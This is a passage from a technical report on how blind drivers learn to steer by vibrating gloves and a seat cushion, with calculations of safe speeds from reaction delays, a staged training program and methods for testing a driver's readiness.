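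Finally, a car can ask too many questions. Kronhardt and colleagues report that three people who used a robot arm every day said they had given up on basic tasks such as eating with it because they had to switch modes so often. In a car, signs of too many questions would be slower answers or the same answer every time. The blind passengers in Ma and colleagues' study already disliked hearing about things they couldn't act on, and a question whose answer changes nothing would probably annoy them more. If a user has chosen to wait at the last ten blockages, the car should offer to wait by default and ask only when the delay is unusually long.

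## How slower responses during learning affect safety

In D'Angio's glove tests, a driver who already knew how to use the gloves took 357 milliseconds to start turning. Someone wearing them for the first time has to remember what each finger means, and will sometimes turn late or the wrong way. Practice should make a driver's responses quicker, more consistent, more often correct and less tiring. Consistency probably matters most for safety, because the software can allow for a delay only if the delay is predictable.

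### What a reaction-time test can miss

A learner's average delay can stay about the same while the driving gets worse. When D'Angio's driver used the gloves and the seat together, the delays were similar to those with each device alone, but the tracking errors roughly doubled. The overload was also irregular, and in a typical run with several hard turns, the driver ignored the speed cues in only one.

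Wrong responses are another problem, and experience doesn't eliminate them. On the lap that included the barrel gate, the blind driver once turned the wheel left for about two seconds while the gloves were signaling right. He noticed and corrected the mistake with little effect on the car's path. Just before the mistake, the planner had spent about four seconds switching between very different routes around a cardboard box, which may have confused him. A wrong turn is worse than a late one because the driver has to undo it before turning the correct way.

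### How much people improve

Nobody seems to have published data on how blind people's delays and errors change as they learn to drive by touch, from their first attempt onward. Brown reports that Lewis and Riccobono practiced for seven days in the months before Daytona, but gives no scores for those days.

The clearest measured gain is among sighted drivers taking over from automation. In Zhang and colleagues' analysis, they took over about a second faster the second time than the first.

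Later gains may be much smaller. In *Decoding Driver Takeover Behaviour in Conditional Automation with Immersive Virtual Reality* (2024), drivers averaged 23.66 meters per second in their first voluntary takeover, slowed in the second, and averaged 23.72 from the third onward. Their side-to-side stability stayed the same, and their speed control became only slightly steadier. The paper suggests that the later rise in speed could reflect learning or greater confidence. The difference matters for a new driver, because confidence without skill makes a crash more likely.

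Researchers who study takeovers often try to keep learning from affecting their results. In *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (2025), drivers in a simulator faced nine takeovers at 100 kilometers per hour, each with 7 seconds to avoid a collision. They first had a ten-minute practice drive, and the researchers varied the order of the scenarios and the timing of the requests. These steps make the comparison between scenarios fairer, but the results leave out beginners' first responses, which are probably their slowest.

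Steering continuously without sight is likely to take longer to learn than answering a single alert. People guided only by sound have stayed on a simulated track with sharp bends for five minutes, but they needed extensive practice and had to know how the system worked. Designers have no published figure for how many hours a new driver will need, so the car has to measure each learner's responses.

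### Why inconsistency is worse than slowness

The planner sends cues early to make up for the driver's delay, so only the part it doesn't allow for makes a turn late:

late distance = speed × (driver's delay − delay the planner allows for)

Suppose the planner allows 0.5 seconds and a learner takes 1.1 seconds, as the experienced driver did at the barrel gate. At 15 miles per hour, the uncovered 0.6 seconds puts the turn 4 meters late. If the car then follows the right curve from the wrong starting point, it also ends up to one side of its intended path:

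sideways error = late distance × sin(angle of the bend)

A turn that starts 4 meters late puts the car 2 meters outside its intended path after a 30-degree bend and 4 meters outside it after a right-angle bend. In practice, the planner would reduce this error by drawing a new path, but the driver would need time to respond to the new cues.

If a learner always takes 1.1 seconds, the planner can simply allow for all of it.

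Suppose another learner averages 0.7 seconds but takes anywhere from 0.4 to 1.2. This person is quicker on average but harder to plan for. At 15 miles per hour, the points where their turns start will vary by up to 5.4 meters, whatever delay the planner allows. If it allows 0.7 seconds, turns will start anywhere from 2 meters too soon to 3.4 meters too late. Allowing 1.2 seconds prevents late turns, but the quickest responses will then start turns 5.4 meters too soon.

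The average can also make a real drive look safer than it was. D'Angio's blind driver averaged only 1.76 feet from the center of the lane over the whole lap at Virginia International Raceway, but he twice came within a foot of leaving the lane. This happened once at the gate and once in the gentle bends near the start, where he strayed 5 feet from the center after his steering had been off by more than 5 degrees for over 7 seconds.

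### Setting a speed limit for a learner

A learner's speed limit should therefore depend on their slow responses. One reasonable choice is the 95th percentile, the delay that only one response in twenty exceeds. For a bend, the limit is:

top speed = room at the side ÷ (uncovered delay × sin(angle of the bend))

The table applies this to a 30-degree bend in an 18-foot lane, where a car as wide as the Ford has 1.8 meters to spare on each side. The last column uses the stopping formula for an obstacle 30 meters ahead, with the gentle braking from D'Angio's stop-signal test. The delays and the planner's 0.5-second allowance for steering are assumptions.

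| Learner's delay | Uncovered delay | Top speed in the bend | Top speed to stop in 30 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 s | 0.2 s | 40 mph | 25 mph |
| 0.9 s | 0.4 s | 20 mph | 24 mph |
| 1.1 s | 0.6 s | 13 mph | 23 mph |
| 1.5 s | 1.0 s | 8 mph | 21 mph |

The car should keep to the lower of the two speeds. If a learner's response time averages 0.7 seconds but has a 95th percentile of 1.1 seconds, using the average would give a limit of 25 miles per hour, almost twice the 13 miles per hour that their slow responses allow.

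Slow responses reduce the safe speed for steering much more than for stopping, because braking accounts for most of the stopping distance. A learner tested only on the stop signal could therefore seem ready for bends that they would take too wide.

The limit of 13 miles per hour assumes that the car enters the bend in the center of the lane. If the car is already 1.76 feet toward the outside of the bend, which is the experienced driver's average distance from center, the limit drops to about 9 miles per hour.

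A limit set at the 95th percentile also leaves about one response in 20 slower than the limit. D'Angio's driver made 15 steering corrections in one 30-second bend. At that rate, the driver would make 300 corrections in ten minutes, about 15 of them slower than the limit. Most corrections are small, so a late one often does little harm, but the car still needs a fallback for late corrections that could be dangerous.

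Estimating the limit takes many responses. After only ten, the number D'Angio collected for each size of jump and glove setting, there is a 60% chance that all ten delays were shorter than the learner's true 95th percentile. Bringing that chance below 5% takes 59 independent responses. Until then, the car should add a margin to the slowest delay it has recorded.

Takeover times from other cars are a poor substitute for times measured in the car the learner drives. Liang and colleagues cite records of 1,143 takeovers in cars from four manufacturers, in which average times ranged from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds between manufacturers. A learner who switches to a different car or new gloves should probably start again with a lower limit.

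### Ways to allow for slow responses

| Remedy | Does it help with a steady delay? | Does it help with an unpredictable delay? | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower speed | Yes | Yes | A slow car can be a hazard in traffic |
| Wider margins | Yes | Yes | Public roads rarely have the space |
| Fewer decisions | Somewhat | Probably, by preventing some lapses | The learner gets less practice |
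| Earlier cues | Yes, almost completely | Only partly | Some turns start too soon |
| Software that models the driver | Yes | Very little | Cues change as the model changes |

Lower speed is the most dependable of these, since halving the speed halves the distance the car covers during any delay, including an unexpected one. The Virginia Tech team allowed 25 miles per hour on the straight, 10 in the sharp bends and 5 in the tightest ones. It also widened the lane from 18 to 22 feet where the driver had to dodge boxes. Both measures are easy on a closed course, but lane width on a public road is fixed.

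Taking a task away could help a beginner more than giving better cues. Adding the seat doubled the steering error of D'Angio's driver. If it does the same for a learner, letting the driving system control the speed at first would cut that error by about half. The learner could take over the speed once their steering is consistent.

In an interview for Popular Science's *How a Blind Man Drove the Daytona Speedway* (2011), Riccobono suggested a different kind of early cue: a voice like a GPS system's, announcing a left turn in 500 feet. At 25 miles per hour, that is nearly 14 seconds of notice. The driver would still need the gloves to know exactly when and how far to turn, but would already know which hand to expect the vibration on. This might make responses more consistent, which sending the same vibration earlier would not do. The voice would have to finish before the vibration began so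 that the learner didn't have to follow both at once.

### Software that learns how a person drives

The program that D'Angio's team used at Daytona gives every driver the same cue for the same error. D'Angio's adaptive program instead tailors the cues to the person at the wheel:

1. Two neural networks, one for steering and one for speed, predict how the driver will respond to possible cues.
2. The program searches for the cues whose predicted result comes closest to the planned steering and speed.
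3. The gloves and seat deliver those cues, and the program records what the driver does.
4. The networks adjust to the new data, and the cycle repeats.

Chemical plants and oil refineries use this method, called model predictive control, to manage processes that respond slowly. It suits a driver whose errors follow a pattern. For example, someone who always turns the wheel three quarters as far as cued needs a cue for 53 degrees to turn it 40.

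Learners are harder to model because they keep changing. Suppose this driver realizes they have been turning too little and starts following the cues exactly. They will now turn 53 degrees when the road requires 40, until the software adjusts its cues. The driver may then conclude that turning less was right after all. A program for beginners should probably change its corrections slowly, or keep them fixed during each practice session, so that the driver and the software don't keep adjusting to each other.

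The model also can't predict a lapse that has no warning signs. At the gate, the driver was 1.1 seconds late. He had turned the wheel the wrong way earlier on the lap, but that was a different kind of mistake and probably wouldn't have helped the program predict a slow response. Responses to rare events are also hard to predict. A learner may make hundreds of steering corrections in a session but respond to only a few stop signals, so the program has very little data on the response that matters most. The stop signal should always feel the same, whatever the program has learned about the driver.

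D'Angio tested the adaptive program with a blind driver in a simulator, on a copy of the Daytona course with two hairpin bends. The full-course test of the fixed program was on a real track, where the driver could feel the car move. A difference in results could therefore come from the setting instead of the software. Adapting the cues may well help a driver with steady habits, but these tests are not a good reason to let a learner drive faster.

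### When to stop a learner who leaves the path

Brown reports that, under an early rule, the Ford was shut down whenever it left its 18-foot path, which often happened in corners. A shutdown there keeps the driver from learning to recover, because they never feel how the cues change as the car comes back into line. That may be why Lewis and Riccobono improved once the team relaxed the rule. But the only evidence is Lewis's recollection, and they would probably have improved somewhat with practice anyway.

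How long the car can wait depends on its speed and the angle at which it is leaving the path. If the path runs down the middle of the 30-foot track, there are 6 feet (1.8 meters) of spare pavement on each side. The car has to start braking early enough to stop on that pavement:

time to correct = (spare width − braking distance × sin(angle)) ÷ (speed × sin(angle))

The table gives the results for hard braking at 7 meters per second squared, starting when the car's side crosses the edge of the path.

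| Speed | Leaving at 5 degrees | Leaving at 10 degrees |
|---|---|---|
| 15 mph | 2.6 s | 1.1 s |
| 25 mph | 1.0 s | 0.1 s |

A learner who may take 1.1 seconds to respond has a fair chance to correct a shallow error at 15 miles per hour. At 25 miles per hour and an angle of 10 degrees, the car has to brake almost immediately. A fixed line at the edge of the path is therefore too strict for slow, shallow errors, but moving it further out would make it too lenient for fast, steep ones. The car should continuously recalculate the time left to respond and step in when it falls below the time the learner takes in a slow response.

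The car could first slow down without stopping, which would give the learner more time and keep the exercise going. If the error kept growing, the car would stop. A 12-foot lane with a ditch on one side and oncoming traffic on the other has no spare pavement, so the driving system should correct the steering before the car leaves the lane.

### Seven hours with the gloves

Skin gets used to vibration and people get tired, so drivers might respond worse at the end of the day than at the start. To check for this, D'Angio had two drivers follow the same steering signal before and after about seven hours of practice with the gloves, on each of three days.

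On average, neither driver's responses got worse. Both overshot the last peak of the signal at the same point before and after the day's driving, but afterwards they wobbled less while correcting the overshoot. D'Angio attributes this to practice. In a similar test of the seat, one driver's responses also did not get worse over about three hours of use.

The results are good evidence that the gloves don't quickly become hard to feel. They are weaker evidence about fatigue, because the day's practice may have improved the drivers' responses by as much as tiredness slowed them. Following the same signal repeatedly could also have helped. The drivers also knew they were taking a short test, and tired people can often concentrate for a minute. A tired driver might do well on the test and still miss a cue during a long, quiet stretch.

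D'Angio suggested a more direct test for numbness, in which single motors vibrate at random and the driver responds to each with an agreed action. The car could detect fatigue from the corrections the driver already makes. If the slowest responses of the last ten minutes were much slower than the slowest at the start of the session, the car could lower the speed limit and suggest a break, even if the average response time had barely changed.

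## Training before live driving

Lewis and Riccobono spread their seven days of practice over several months. They and other blind drivers began on the Virginia Tech campus, then moved to a nearby test road and to Virginia International Raceway. The two drivers in D'Angio's three-day glove test got about 21 hours of practice. Many US states require sighted teenagers to complete 40 or 50 hours of supervised practice before driving alone.

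The drivers could also practice in a simulator, which used the same gloves, seat cushion and software as the Ford. They sat in a desk chair and used a game steering wheel and pedals, and the program could simulate a real road or a made-up one.

D'Angio's team trained drivers to prioritize the stop signal, then steering, then speed, which partly explains why they missed speed cues in hard turns. A safer rule would let drivers postpone only the cues to speed up. SpeedStrip gives those cues on the legs and the cues to slow down on the back, so an instructor could teach drivers that the leg cues are the only ones they can ignore in a bend.

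### A program in seven stages

Nobody seems to have published a full training program for blind drivers. The stages below build on the Virginia Tech practice, but the standards for moving from one stage to the next are untested suggestions.

| Stage | Aim | The learner is ready to move on when they | How it goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Cues at rest | Tell every cue apart | Identify cues in random order, and can still do so the next day | They feel which hand is vibrating but guess the finger |
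| 2. Steering alone | Turn the wheel by the right amount | Follow unfamiliar bends without weaving | They chase every vibration and overshoot |
| 3. Speed alone | Match a target speed | Slow down smoothly from several speeds | They brake hard at every cue |
| 4. Both together | Steer without forgetting speed | Obey cues to slow down, even in hard bends | They stop noticing the seat |
| 5. Stop-signal drills | Stop at once, whatever else is happening | Stop promptly when they don't expect the signal | They learn when the signal usually comes |
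| 6. Simulated faults | Stop when the cues stop making sense | Stop for faults they can feel, and rarely for anything else | They come to believe they can feel every fault |
| 7. Closed course | Combine all of this in a moving car | Drive changed layouts repeatedly without help | They memorize the track |

The first six stages should begin in the simulator, so the learner knows the stop signal before they drive a real car. The learner can then repeat stages 2 to 6 in the car, in an empty parking lot.

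Learners can practice recognizing the vibration cues while the car is parked. A writer for AFB, the American Foundation for the Blind, tried a simulation of the gloves in the Ford and found that a slight vibration clearly showed which way to turn. Telling which finger is vibrating probably takes more practice. D'Angio's proposed test for numbness, in which motors vibrate one at a time in random order, would also make a good exercise. The learner should repeat it with the engine running, since the dune buggy's engine had masked the chair's vibrations.

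Learners can practice steering and speed separately, with the driving system controlling the speed during steering practice. Steering practice can start with sudden changes of angle because drivers follow them better than steady ones. In the speed exercises, the learner has to know when to brake and when just to ease off the accelerator. When the seat used four positions per direction, D'Angio's driver eased off for the two mildest cues to slow down and braked for the two strongest. With only two positions, he mixed easing off with taps on the brake. Someone who has never driven will also need to learn that an automatic car creeps forward when they lift their foot off the brake.

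Learners should practice steering and speed separately only for a short time, and start combining them at low speed once they can follow each kind of cue. Wada (2019), in *Simultaneous Achievement of Driver Assistance and Skill Development*, reviews research on training and distinguishes two ways to divide a task. Practicing successive phases separately, such as the approach to a bend and the bend itself, tends to work well. Separating skills that people must eventually use at the same time is riskier, and the benefit disappears if the skills depend heavily on each other. Steering and speed are heavily dependent because a faster car drifts further for the same steering error.

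D'Angio's team had a driver follow one minute of recorded steering and speed cues together in an open parking lot. The cues were for bends and a stop sign that weren't actually in the lot, so there was nothing to hit. This is a good exercise for beginners as long as the recording changes from run to run.

**Stop-signal drills.** D'Angio's single measured response came from a driver who was already braking. A learner should also practice stopping with a foot on the accelerator, in the middle of a hard turn, and after several minutes without any cue. The drills should include ordinary cues to slow down, because a learner who makes an emergency stop for one could cause a crash behind them.

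The Ford's computer controlled every motor separately, so an instructor could simulate a fault by switching off one finger's motor without touching the gloves. In D'Angio's example settings for a stationary car, the ring finger covers steering errors of 32 to 64 degrees. If its motor fails while the learner is correcting a larger error, the vibration on the little finger will stop when the error falls to 64 degrees, and the learner may hold the wheel there, thinking the angle is right.

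Vibrations normally stop after one on the index finger, so the learner should suspect this fault if they stop straight after one on the little finger. Two fingers vibrating at once is also suspicious, because DriveGrip never does this when it is working properly. In both cases the learner should brake to a stop. Some of these stops will be unnecessary, because a sudden change of plan can also skip a finger, but an unnecessary stop does little harm on a closed course.

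Training on a closed course should start with an empty track, then add the elements of the raceway tests one at a time. Those tests had fixed barrels, boxes dropped from a vehicle, and a finish line where the driver had to stop accurately. Hong told Brown that the team threw boxes from a van at Daytona to show that nobody had planned the route around them. In training, random obstacles would also show whether the learner was following the cues or had memorized the course. After each lap, a blind learner could find their own mistakes by touching a raised drawing of the planned and actual paths.

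### What a simulator without motion leaves out

In the Ford, drivers could feel the car gaining or losing speed, and used this to make small corrections when SpeedStrip gave no cues. On the fast straight at the raceway, the blind driver sped up from 15 to 25 miles per hour in about five seconds without overshooting. He then held his speed for the rest of the straight without cues from the seat.

A learner in the simulator lacks that feeling, so their speed may drift until the seat vibrates, and they may then overcorrect. This could make their speed control look worse than it would in a car.

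The simulator can also make learners look better than they are, because they sit in a desk chair and can't feel when they take a bend too fast. The tightest of the raceway's 10-mile-per-hour bends had a radius of 81 feet. At the speed limit, the sideways force on the driver is about a twelfth of their weight, but at 25 miles per hour it would be half their weight. A learner could get used to braking late in the simulator and only discover in the car how unpleasant or dangerous that is.

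D'Angio thought the simulator was reasonably accurate for training drivers. This claim is more convincing for steering than for speed, because the gloves provide most of the steering information in both the simulator and the car. Learners should therefore repeat the speed exercises from the beginning in a real car, however well they did in the simulator.

A beginner could also experience real motion without controlling the car, by riding in the passenger seat while it drove itself and turning a dummy wheel in response to the gloves. They would feel how a correctly driven bend moves their body, and the software would record how they turned the wheel. But they wouldn't feel the effects of their own mistakes, so this could only be a step between the simulator and the driver's seat.

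### Why help should fade

A motor can help a beginner by turning the steering wheel while they hold it, but they may learn to rely on the motor to steer.

*Cyber Racing Coach* (Shen, Yu and colleagues, 2025) compared three ways of training people to steer a simulated race car. The 48 participants steered while watching a screen, and the computer controlled the speed. Each person drove 8 runs without help, then 25 training runs, and after a ten-minute break another 8 runs without help. During training, one group had no help, and another had constant help from a motor that steered and canceled out the force of the driver's hands. For the third group, the help faded from full to none.

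How much the help faded depended on how well people drove. The researchers scored each run from 0 to 100 for completing the lap, speed and staying on the track. On a 100-point scale of help, a score of 70 added 16 points to the next run, while a perfect score removed 15. The program then adjusted the help to stay close to a planned curve, so everyone's help reached zero by the end of training.

| Help during training | Average score before | Average score after | Gain | Standard deviation between people afterwards |
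|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43 | 68 | 25 | 22 |
| Constant | 39 | 63 | 24 | 23 |
| Fading | 50 | 87 | 37 | 8 |

People who had trained with fading help scored significantly higher than either of the other groups. They also finished every lap in the final test. Some of their advantage may come from their higher starting score, but the groups did not differ significantly at the start, and the fading-help group also gained about 12 points more than the others.

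Constant help was neither better nor significantly worse than practicing alone, but it hid how little people had learned. The group that received it averaged about 95 by the end of training and dropped to 63 when the help was removed. Shen and colleagues suggest that the sudden change confused these drivers and made them turn late, so a few more runs might have closed part of the gap. The lesson for instructors is to schedule regular runs without help and judge readiness only by those.

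The participants could see, most had driven a race car or go-kart before, and the final test came only ten minutes after training. The experiment is therefore weak evidence of what a blind driver would remember a week later. Wada discusses assistance for sighted drivers, so the paper is not direct evidence about blind drivers either. Wada argues that assistance should match the difficulty of the task to the driver's skill, so that the driver has to make an effort but isn't overwhelmed. The main example is reverse parking, where force on the steering wheel improved people's performance during assistance and their skill afterwards.

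A blind driver will always need some help. Shen and colleagues' drivers could look at the road when the motor stopped steering for them, but a blind driver who lost the gloves' cues would have nothing to steer by. The cues therefore have to stay at full strength while the motor's help fades. At first, the motor could turn the wheel as the gloves vibrated, so that the learner felt how far to turn for each cue. It would then gradually push less.

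A learner might follow the motor's pull on the wheel and ignore the gloves. If their errors rose sharply in a run without the motor, they would need more practice with the gloves alone. On a real track, the motor's help should fade only when the learner is ready, not by a fixed deadline as in the experiment.

### What established training programs can teach

Bioptic drivers, cane travelers and guide dog handlers all learn to move safely with limited or no sight. Their instructors have far more experience teaching these skills than anyone has teaching blind people to drive.

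A bioptic telescope is a small telescope mounted high on a pair of glasses. The driver looks through the ordinary lenses most of the time and dips their head to glance briefly through the telescope, for example at a distant sign. Training usually starts with finding and focusing on targets while standing still. Many programs then have the person spot signs and hazards from the passenger seat before they drive. This sequence supports teaching the device before driving and is a precedent for letting blind learners ride as passengers first. However, a bioptic driver can still see the road well enough to pull over if the telescope breaks, while a blind driver whose gloves fail needs the car to stop itself.

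Orientation and mobility instructors teach blind people to know where they are and to travel safely, often with a white cane. Lessons commonly progress from indoor spaces to quiet streets and then to busy intersections. Near the end, an instructor may leave the student in an unfamiliar place to find the way to a destination. Balaian (2026) interviewed four experienced instructors in France for *New Challenges for Urban Mobility of Visually Impaired Pedestrians*. They said each person learns to travel independently according to their own abilities and surroundings, and they wanted their students to gain autonomy, safety and comfort.

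This is a good argument for fitting driver training to the person. Someone who has driven before, like Lewis, will need less explanation of what a car does. The French instructors also warned that a once reliable strategy can become insufficient when vehicles are quieter or spaces are shared with other traffic. A blind driver would similarly need retraining when the roads or the car's software change.

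Problem-solving skills are harder to transfer from walking to driving. A lost pedestrian can stop, feel for the curb and ask for directions. A driver following signals from gloves has little information and very little time, so practice on foot doesn't prepare them to solve problems at 25 miles per hour. These skills are much more useful for deciding on the route and the drop-off point.

Guide dog schools train the dog first, then the dog and handler together, usually for a few weeks. Before the handler works with a dog, an instructor often takes the dog's place and holds the other end of the harness. Later, a staff member may deliberately drive a car into the team's path. The dog has to stop or back up despite the handler's command, and the handler has to follow it without resisting.

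A blind driver should rehearse being overruled by the driving system. In a parking lot, the instructor could ask for a turn that the system will block, so that the learner feels the car brake and practices not fighting it. Otherwise the learner may first experience this in an emergency, and pull on the wheel or press the accelerator in alarm.

The comparison with a guide dog works best when the user makes a request, such as asking to pass a tractor, and the car refuses. When the user steers by cues, the roles are reversed, with the car giving commands and the person carrying them out. The driver also can't investigate a refusal the way a handler can, by feeling ahead with a foot, so the car should explain aloud why it stopped.

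### Teaching what the car cannot do

A lecture may not convince learners that the road can be blocked when the gloves are silent, because silence has always been safe during their hours of practice. A demonstration with a parked car could work better. The instructor puts a barrel in front of the car, and the gloves signal a path around it. The instructor then deletes the barrel from the software's map, and the gloves stop signaling. The learner gets out, walks forward and feels that the barrel is still there.

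Distances are also easier to grasp on foot. A learner can walk the length of the planner's 30-meter map, which takes more than 20 seconds, and then learn that a car traveling at 25 miles per hour covers it in less than three seconds.

The learner should then explain in their own words what the car might miss, when they should refuse to set off, and what would make them stop. Their hearing may warn them of some dangers, but they should not rely on it, because they may not hear the quiet vehicles that worried the French instructors. Thinking this through helps them decide when not to use the car, and keeps them from concluding after many good drives that it cannot fail.

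### Blind instructors and designers

Blind people improved the Virginia Tech car in ways that sighted engineers might have missed. Brown reports that the blind drivers and a blind engineer on the team suggested cutting the fingertips off the gloves, because blind people need their fingertips to sense their surroundings. They also helped choose the vibration patterns.

A blind instructor who had driven the car could describe a correct turn by how it feels rather than how it looks. They would also know which mistakes come from misreading a cue and which from not trusting it. Nobody seems to have compared blind and sighted instructors for this kind of driving, so the advantage is plausible but unproven.

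According to Balaian, mobility instructors in France must be sighted. In the United States, blind people have taught mobility for decades. Someone must be able to see danger and stop the car, but that person doesn't have to be the instructor. A sighted safety driver could watch the track while a blind instructor taught.

The instructor would need to know which vibrations the learner was feeling. A blind instructor couldn't use the red lights beside the motors, but could feel the same vibrations through a second pair of gloves. The Ford's controller had eight spare output channels, the number a pair of gloves needs.

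But the blind people who shaped the Ford were unusual. Lewis and Riccobono both worked for the Federation, and the committee that chose the Daytona driver wanted someone who could lead the project as well as drive. Designers should also recruit people who find the gloves confusing, have poor feeling in their fingers or are nervous about driving, because their difficulties will show where the training fails.

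## Testing whether a user is ready

A driving examiner usually meets a candidate for the first time on the day of the test and has less than an hour to judge them. This works for sighted drivers partly because the examiner can assume that someone who notices a parked van in time will probably notice a cyclist too. But when a driver who relies on cues from the gloves steers around a van, this shows only that the software can detect vans and that the driver can follow the cues. So the car needs a separate test of what it can detect, and the driver's test has to cover seven things.

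| What to measure | How to test it | What to record |
|---|---|---|
| Slow responses | At least 59 steering cues at unpredictable times | The delay that only one response in twenty exceeds |
| Tracking error | An unfamiliar course with steering and speed cues together | The average, the largest error, and how long errors last |
| Lane position | Bends and straights at every speed the driver will use | The closest approach to the lane edge |
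| Obstacle clearance | Obstacles in random places | The smallest gap on either side of the car |
| Stop signal | Signals at random, some of them in hard turns | Misses and the slowest response |
| False or missing cues | Faults the driver could feel, mixed with normal driving | Faults missed and needless stops |
| Refusing to drive | Situations before setting off, some of them safe | Wrong decisions either way |

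How long a steering error lasts matters because the car keeps drifting until the driver corrects it. D'Angio notes that the car's sideways deviation loosely follows the steering error added up over the last few seconds. A small error that lasts can therefore move the car as far as a large one that the driver corrects immediately.

When testing how a driver responds to false and missing cues, the examiner has to count needless stops as well as missed faults, because a driver could catch every fault just by stopping whenever anything felt odd. The car's test, not the driver's, should cover obstacles that the sensors miss, such as a barrel, because a driver who relies on cues has no way to notice them.

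An interview is a poor way to find out whether someone will refuse to drive with a broken glove, because almost everyone knows they should say no. It would be better for an examiner in the passenger seat to hand the candidate gloves with one dead motor and ask them to set off. In other trials the gloves should work, so that candidates can't pass by refusing every time.

### Scoring a lap of the raceway

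D'Angio's record of a blind driver's 1.1-mile lap at Virginia International Raceway is detailed enough to fill in part of a scoring sheet. The table covers four sections and leaves out the barrel gate, where the driver steered late and used up most of his room.

| Section | Speed limit | Average distance from lane center | Average steering error | Closest to the lane edge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gentle bends | 15 mph | 1.26 ft | 5.2° | 1 ft |
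| Straight | 25 mph | 0.97 ft | 2.9° | 3.5 ft |
| Medium bends | 10 mph | 1.73 ft | 4.5° | 3 ft |
| Thrown boxes (22-foot lane) | 15 mph | 2.49 ft | 8.6° | Just over 1 ft |

The driver was farther from the center on average in the medium bends than in the gentle ones. But he came within 1 foot of the edge in the gentle bends and never within 3 feet of it in the medium ones. The closest approach is the better measure of danger, so an examiner who looked only at averages would have wrongly concluded that the medium bends were more dangerous for him.

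The result also depends on lane width. The car had 6 feet to spare on each side of an 18-foot lane, but would have had only 3 in a 12-foot lane. In the narrower lane, the same path would have left about 6 inches to spare on the straight. The wheels could have reached the line in the medium bends and would have been 2 feet over it in the gentle bends. The planner might have chosen a tighter path in a narrower lane, so these figures may overstate how far the car would have strayed.

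Scores were highest on the straight, but they are the weakest evidence of readiness because the planner gave no instruction to steer for seven seconds, even though the car was slightly off the center of the lane. The same thing happened on every run down that straight, over 24 hours of track time. D'Angio wanted to test whether the lenient tolerance would let the car drift at higher speeds, but he concedes that this section couldn't show it. Before giving credit for a section, an examiner should check how much steering it required.

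The driver left at least 5 feet beside every box, which is a good clearance, but he always passed closer to the lane edge than to the box because the planner gave priority to avoiding obstacles. Driving that close to the edge would be riskier on a road without spare pavement. The boxes were about 150 feet apart on alternate sides, so he reached one about every seven seconds. A driver could learn that pattern, so a test should vary the spacing and the side.

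He also turned the wheel against the cue once and recovered. If that was his only such mistake in the 1.1 miles, his true rate could plausibly be anywhere from five per mile to one in 40 miles. Measuring it properly would take many more laps, or a long series of cues in a parking lot.

The driver was off the requested speed by 1.4 miles per hour on average, but the error reached 13 miles per hour where the limit changed. No driver could avoid that, because the requested speed changes instantly and a car takes time to slow down or speed up. A fairer measure is how quickly and smoothly the driver reaches the new speed. Before the tightest bends, he slowed from 15 to 5 miles per hour in 3.6 seconds and dropped less than 1 mile per hour below the target.

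All these scores are probably flattering, because D'Angio published the results of the driver who best showed what the system could do.

### How many stop signals are enough

If a driver misses a fixed share of stop signals, the chance of obeying many in a row shrinks with every signal:

chance of obeying n signals in a row = (1 − miss rate)ⁿ

By the usual 95% standard, a miss rate remains plausible until that chance falls below 5%. Solving for the miss rate gives:

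highest plausible miss rate = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

This gives about 14% for D'Angio's driver, who obeyed all 20 stop signals when using the gloves and seat together. The last column of the table shows how often that driver could miss a signal if one came every month.

| Signals obeyed in a row | Highest plausible miss rate | A miss could come every |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 14% | 7 months |
| 59 | 5% | 20 months |
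| 299 | 1% | 8 years |
| 2,995 | 0.1% | 83 years |

The calculation assumes that every signal is unexpected. D'Angio's ten runs all used the same recording, which contained two stop signals. If only the two signals in the first run were unexpected, the highest plausible miss rate is 78%.

A test with 299 signals is possible, but it takes about 15 hours of driving at an average of one signal every three minutes. One signal a minute would cut that to about five hours, but the driver would then be waiting for the next signal, unlike on an ordinary trip.

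Requiring 299 successes in a row would also fail many good drivers. Someone who misses one signal in 200, half the 1% limit, has only a 22% chance of passing. Someone who misses one in 1,000 still fails about a quarter of the time. A test that allows one miss needs 473 signals to establish the same standard, but the driver who misses one in 1,000 then passes 92% of the time.

Automatic braking can provide the same level of safety with less testing of the driver. Suppose the car brakes by itself 99 times out of 100 when the driver misses a signal. A driver who has obeyed 59 signals in a row might still miss 5% of them, but the driver and the car would both miss only about one signal in 2,000. This holds only if the driver and the automatic braking don't fail for the same reason, such as a computer crash.

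### What a simulator can test

A driver could respond to 299 stop signals in a simulator over a few weeks, with no wear on a car's brakes. A simulator is also the right place to test faults and obstacles that would be dangerous on a track. Simulator tests can show whether the driver recognizes each cue, turns the right way, and notices when the cues stop making sense. Braking, speed control and lane position need to be tested in a real car, as does whether the driver can feel the cues over the vibration of the road.

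Simulator and track results can be added together only if the driver misses signals equally often in both. Drivers might miss more in the simulator because nothing is at stake, or fewer because a desk chair is still and quiet. An examiner can partly check for a difference by comparing response delays for 60 signals in each. Comparing misses would be less useful, because a driver could obey all 60 signals in the car and still have a miss rate of 5%. Under a cautious rule, a driver could fail because of a bad simulator result, but would need at least 59 successes in the car to pass, however good the simulator results were.

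The examiner also has to decide when to start scoring. In Sucu and Folmer's simulator, where people new to the equipment steered by vibration, 57% of the crashes happened in the first lap and only one crash happened in the last three laps. Candidates should have plenty of practice before the day of the test, but the first lap of the test should count because drivers don't get a practice lap before a real trip.

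### One person, one interface, one version of the software

In the medium bends at the raceway, the driver tended to keep to the inside of the lane. An examiner would normally mark that as a driving fault, but D'Angio suspects that the planner was cutting the corners. Lane position therefore reflects both the driver and the planner. To separate the two, the examiner could have the car drive the same lap by itself with the same software, which the Ford's drive-by-wire controls would have allowed. Any extra deviation on the human lap would come mostly from the driver.

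A pass should cover only the combination that the person drove. Airline pilots similarly need a separate qualification for each type of airliner. For drivers who rely on cues, the same vibration can mean opposite things in different systems. A driver wearing DriveGrip turns toward the vibration, but Sucu and Folmer's interface, modeled on rumble strips, vibrates on the side the car is drifting toward, so the driver turns away from it. Someone who switched from one to the other without training would at first steer the wrong way.

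Software updates can cause the same trouble without the driver changing cars. AAMVA, the association of North American licensing authorities, recommends in its *Guidelines for Regulating Vehicles with Automated Driving Systems* that manufacturers track how a car's automation changes over its life and inform users. The UK government asks in its call for evidence, *Developing the Automated Vehicles Regulatory Framework*, when a software change should require the car to go through authorization again. Both documents address changes to the car, but a simple rule for the driver is to retest when an update changes which cue they feel or when they feel it.

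| Change | What the driver should do |
|---|---|
| New maps or route options | Nothing |
| Better obstacle detection with the same cues | Nothing, though the car needs testing |
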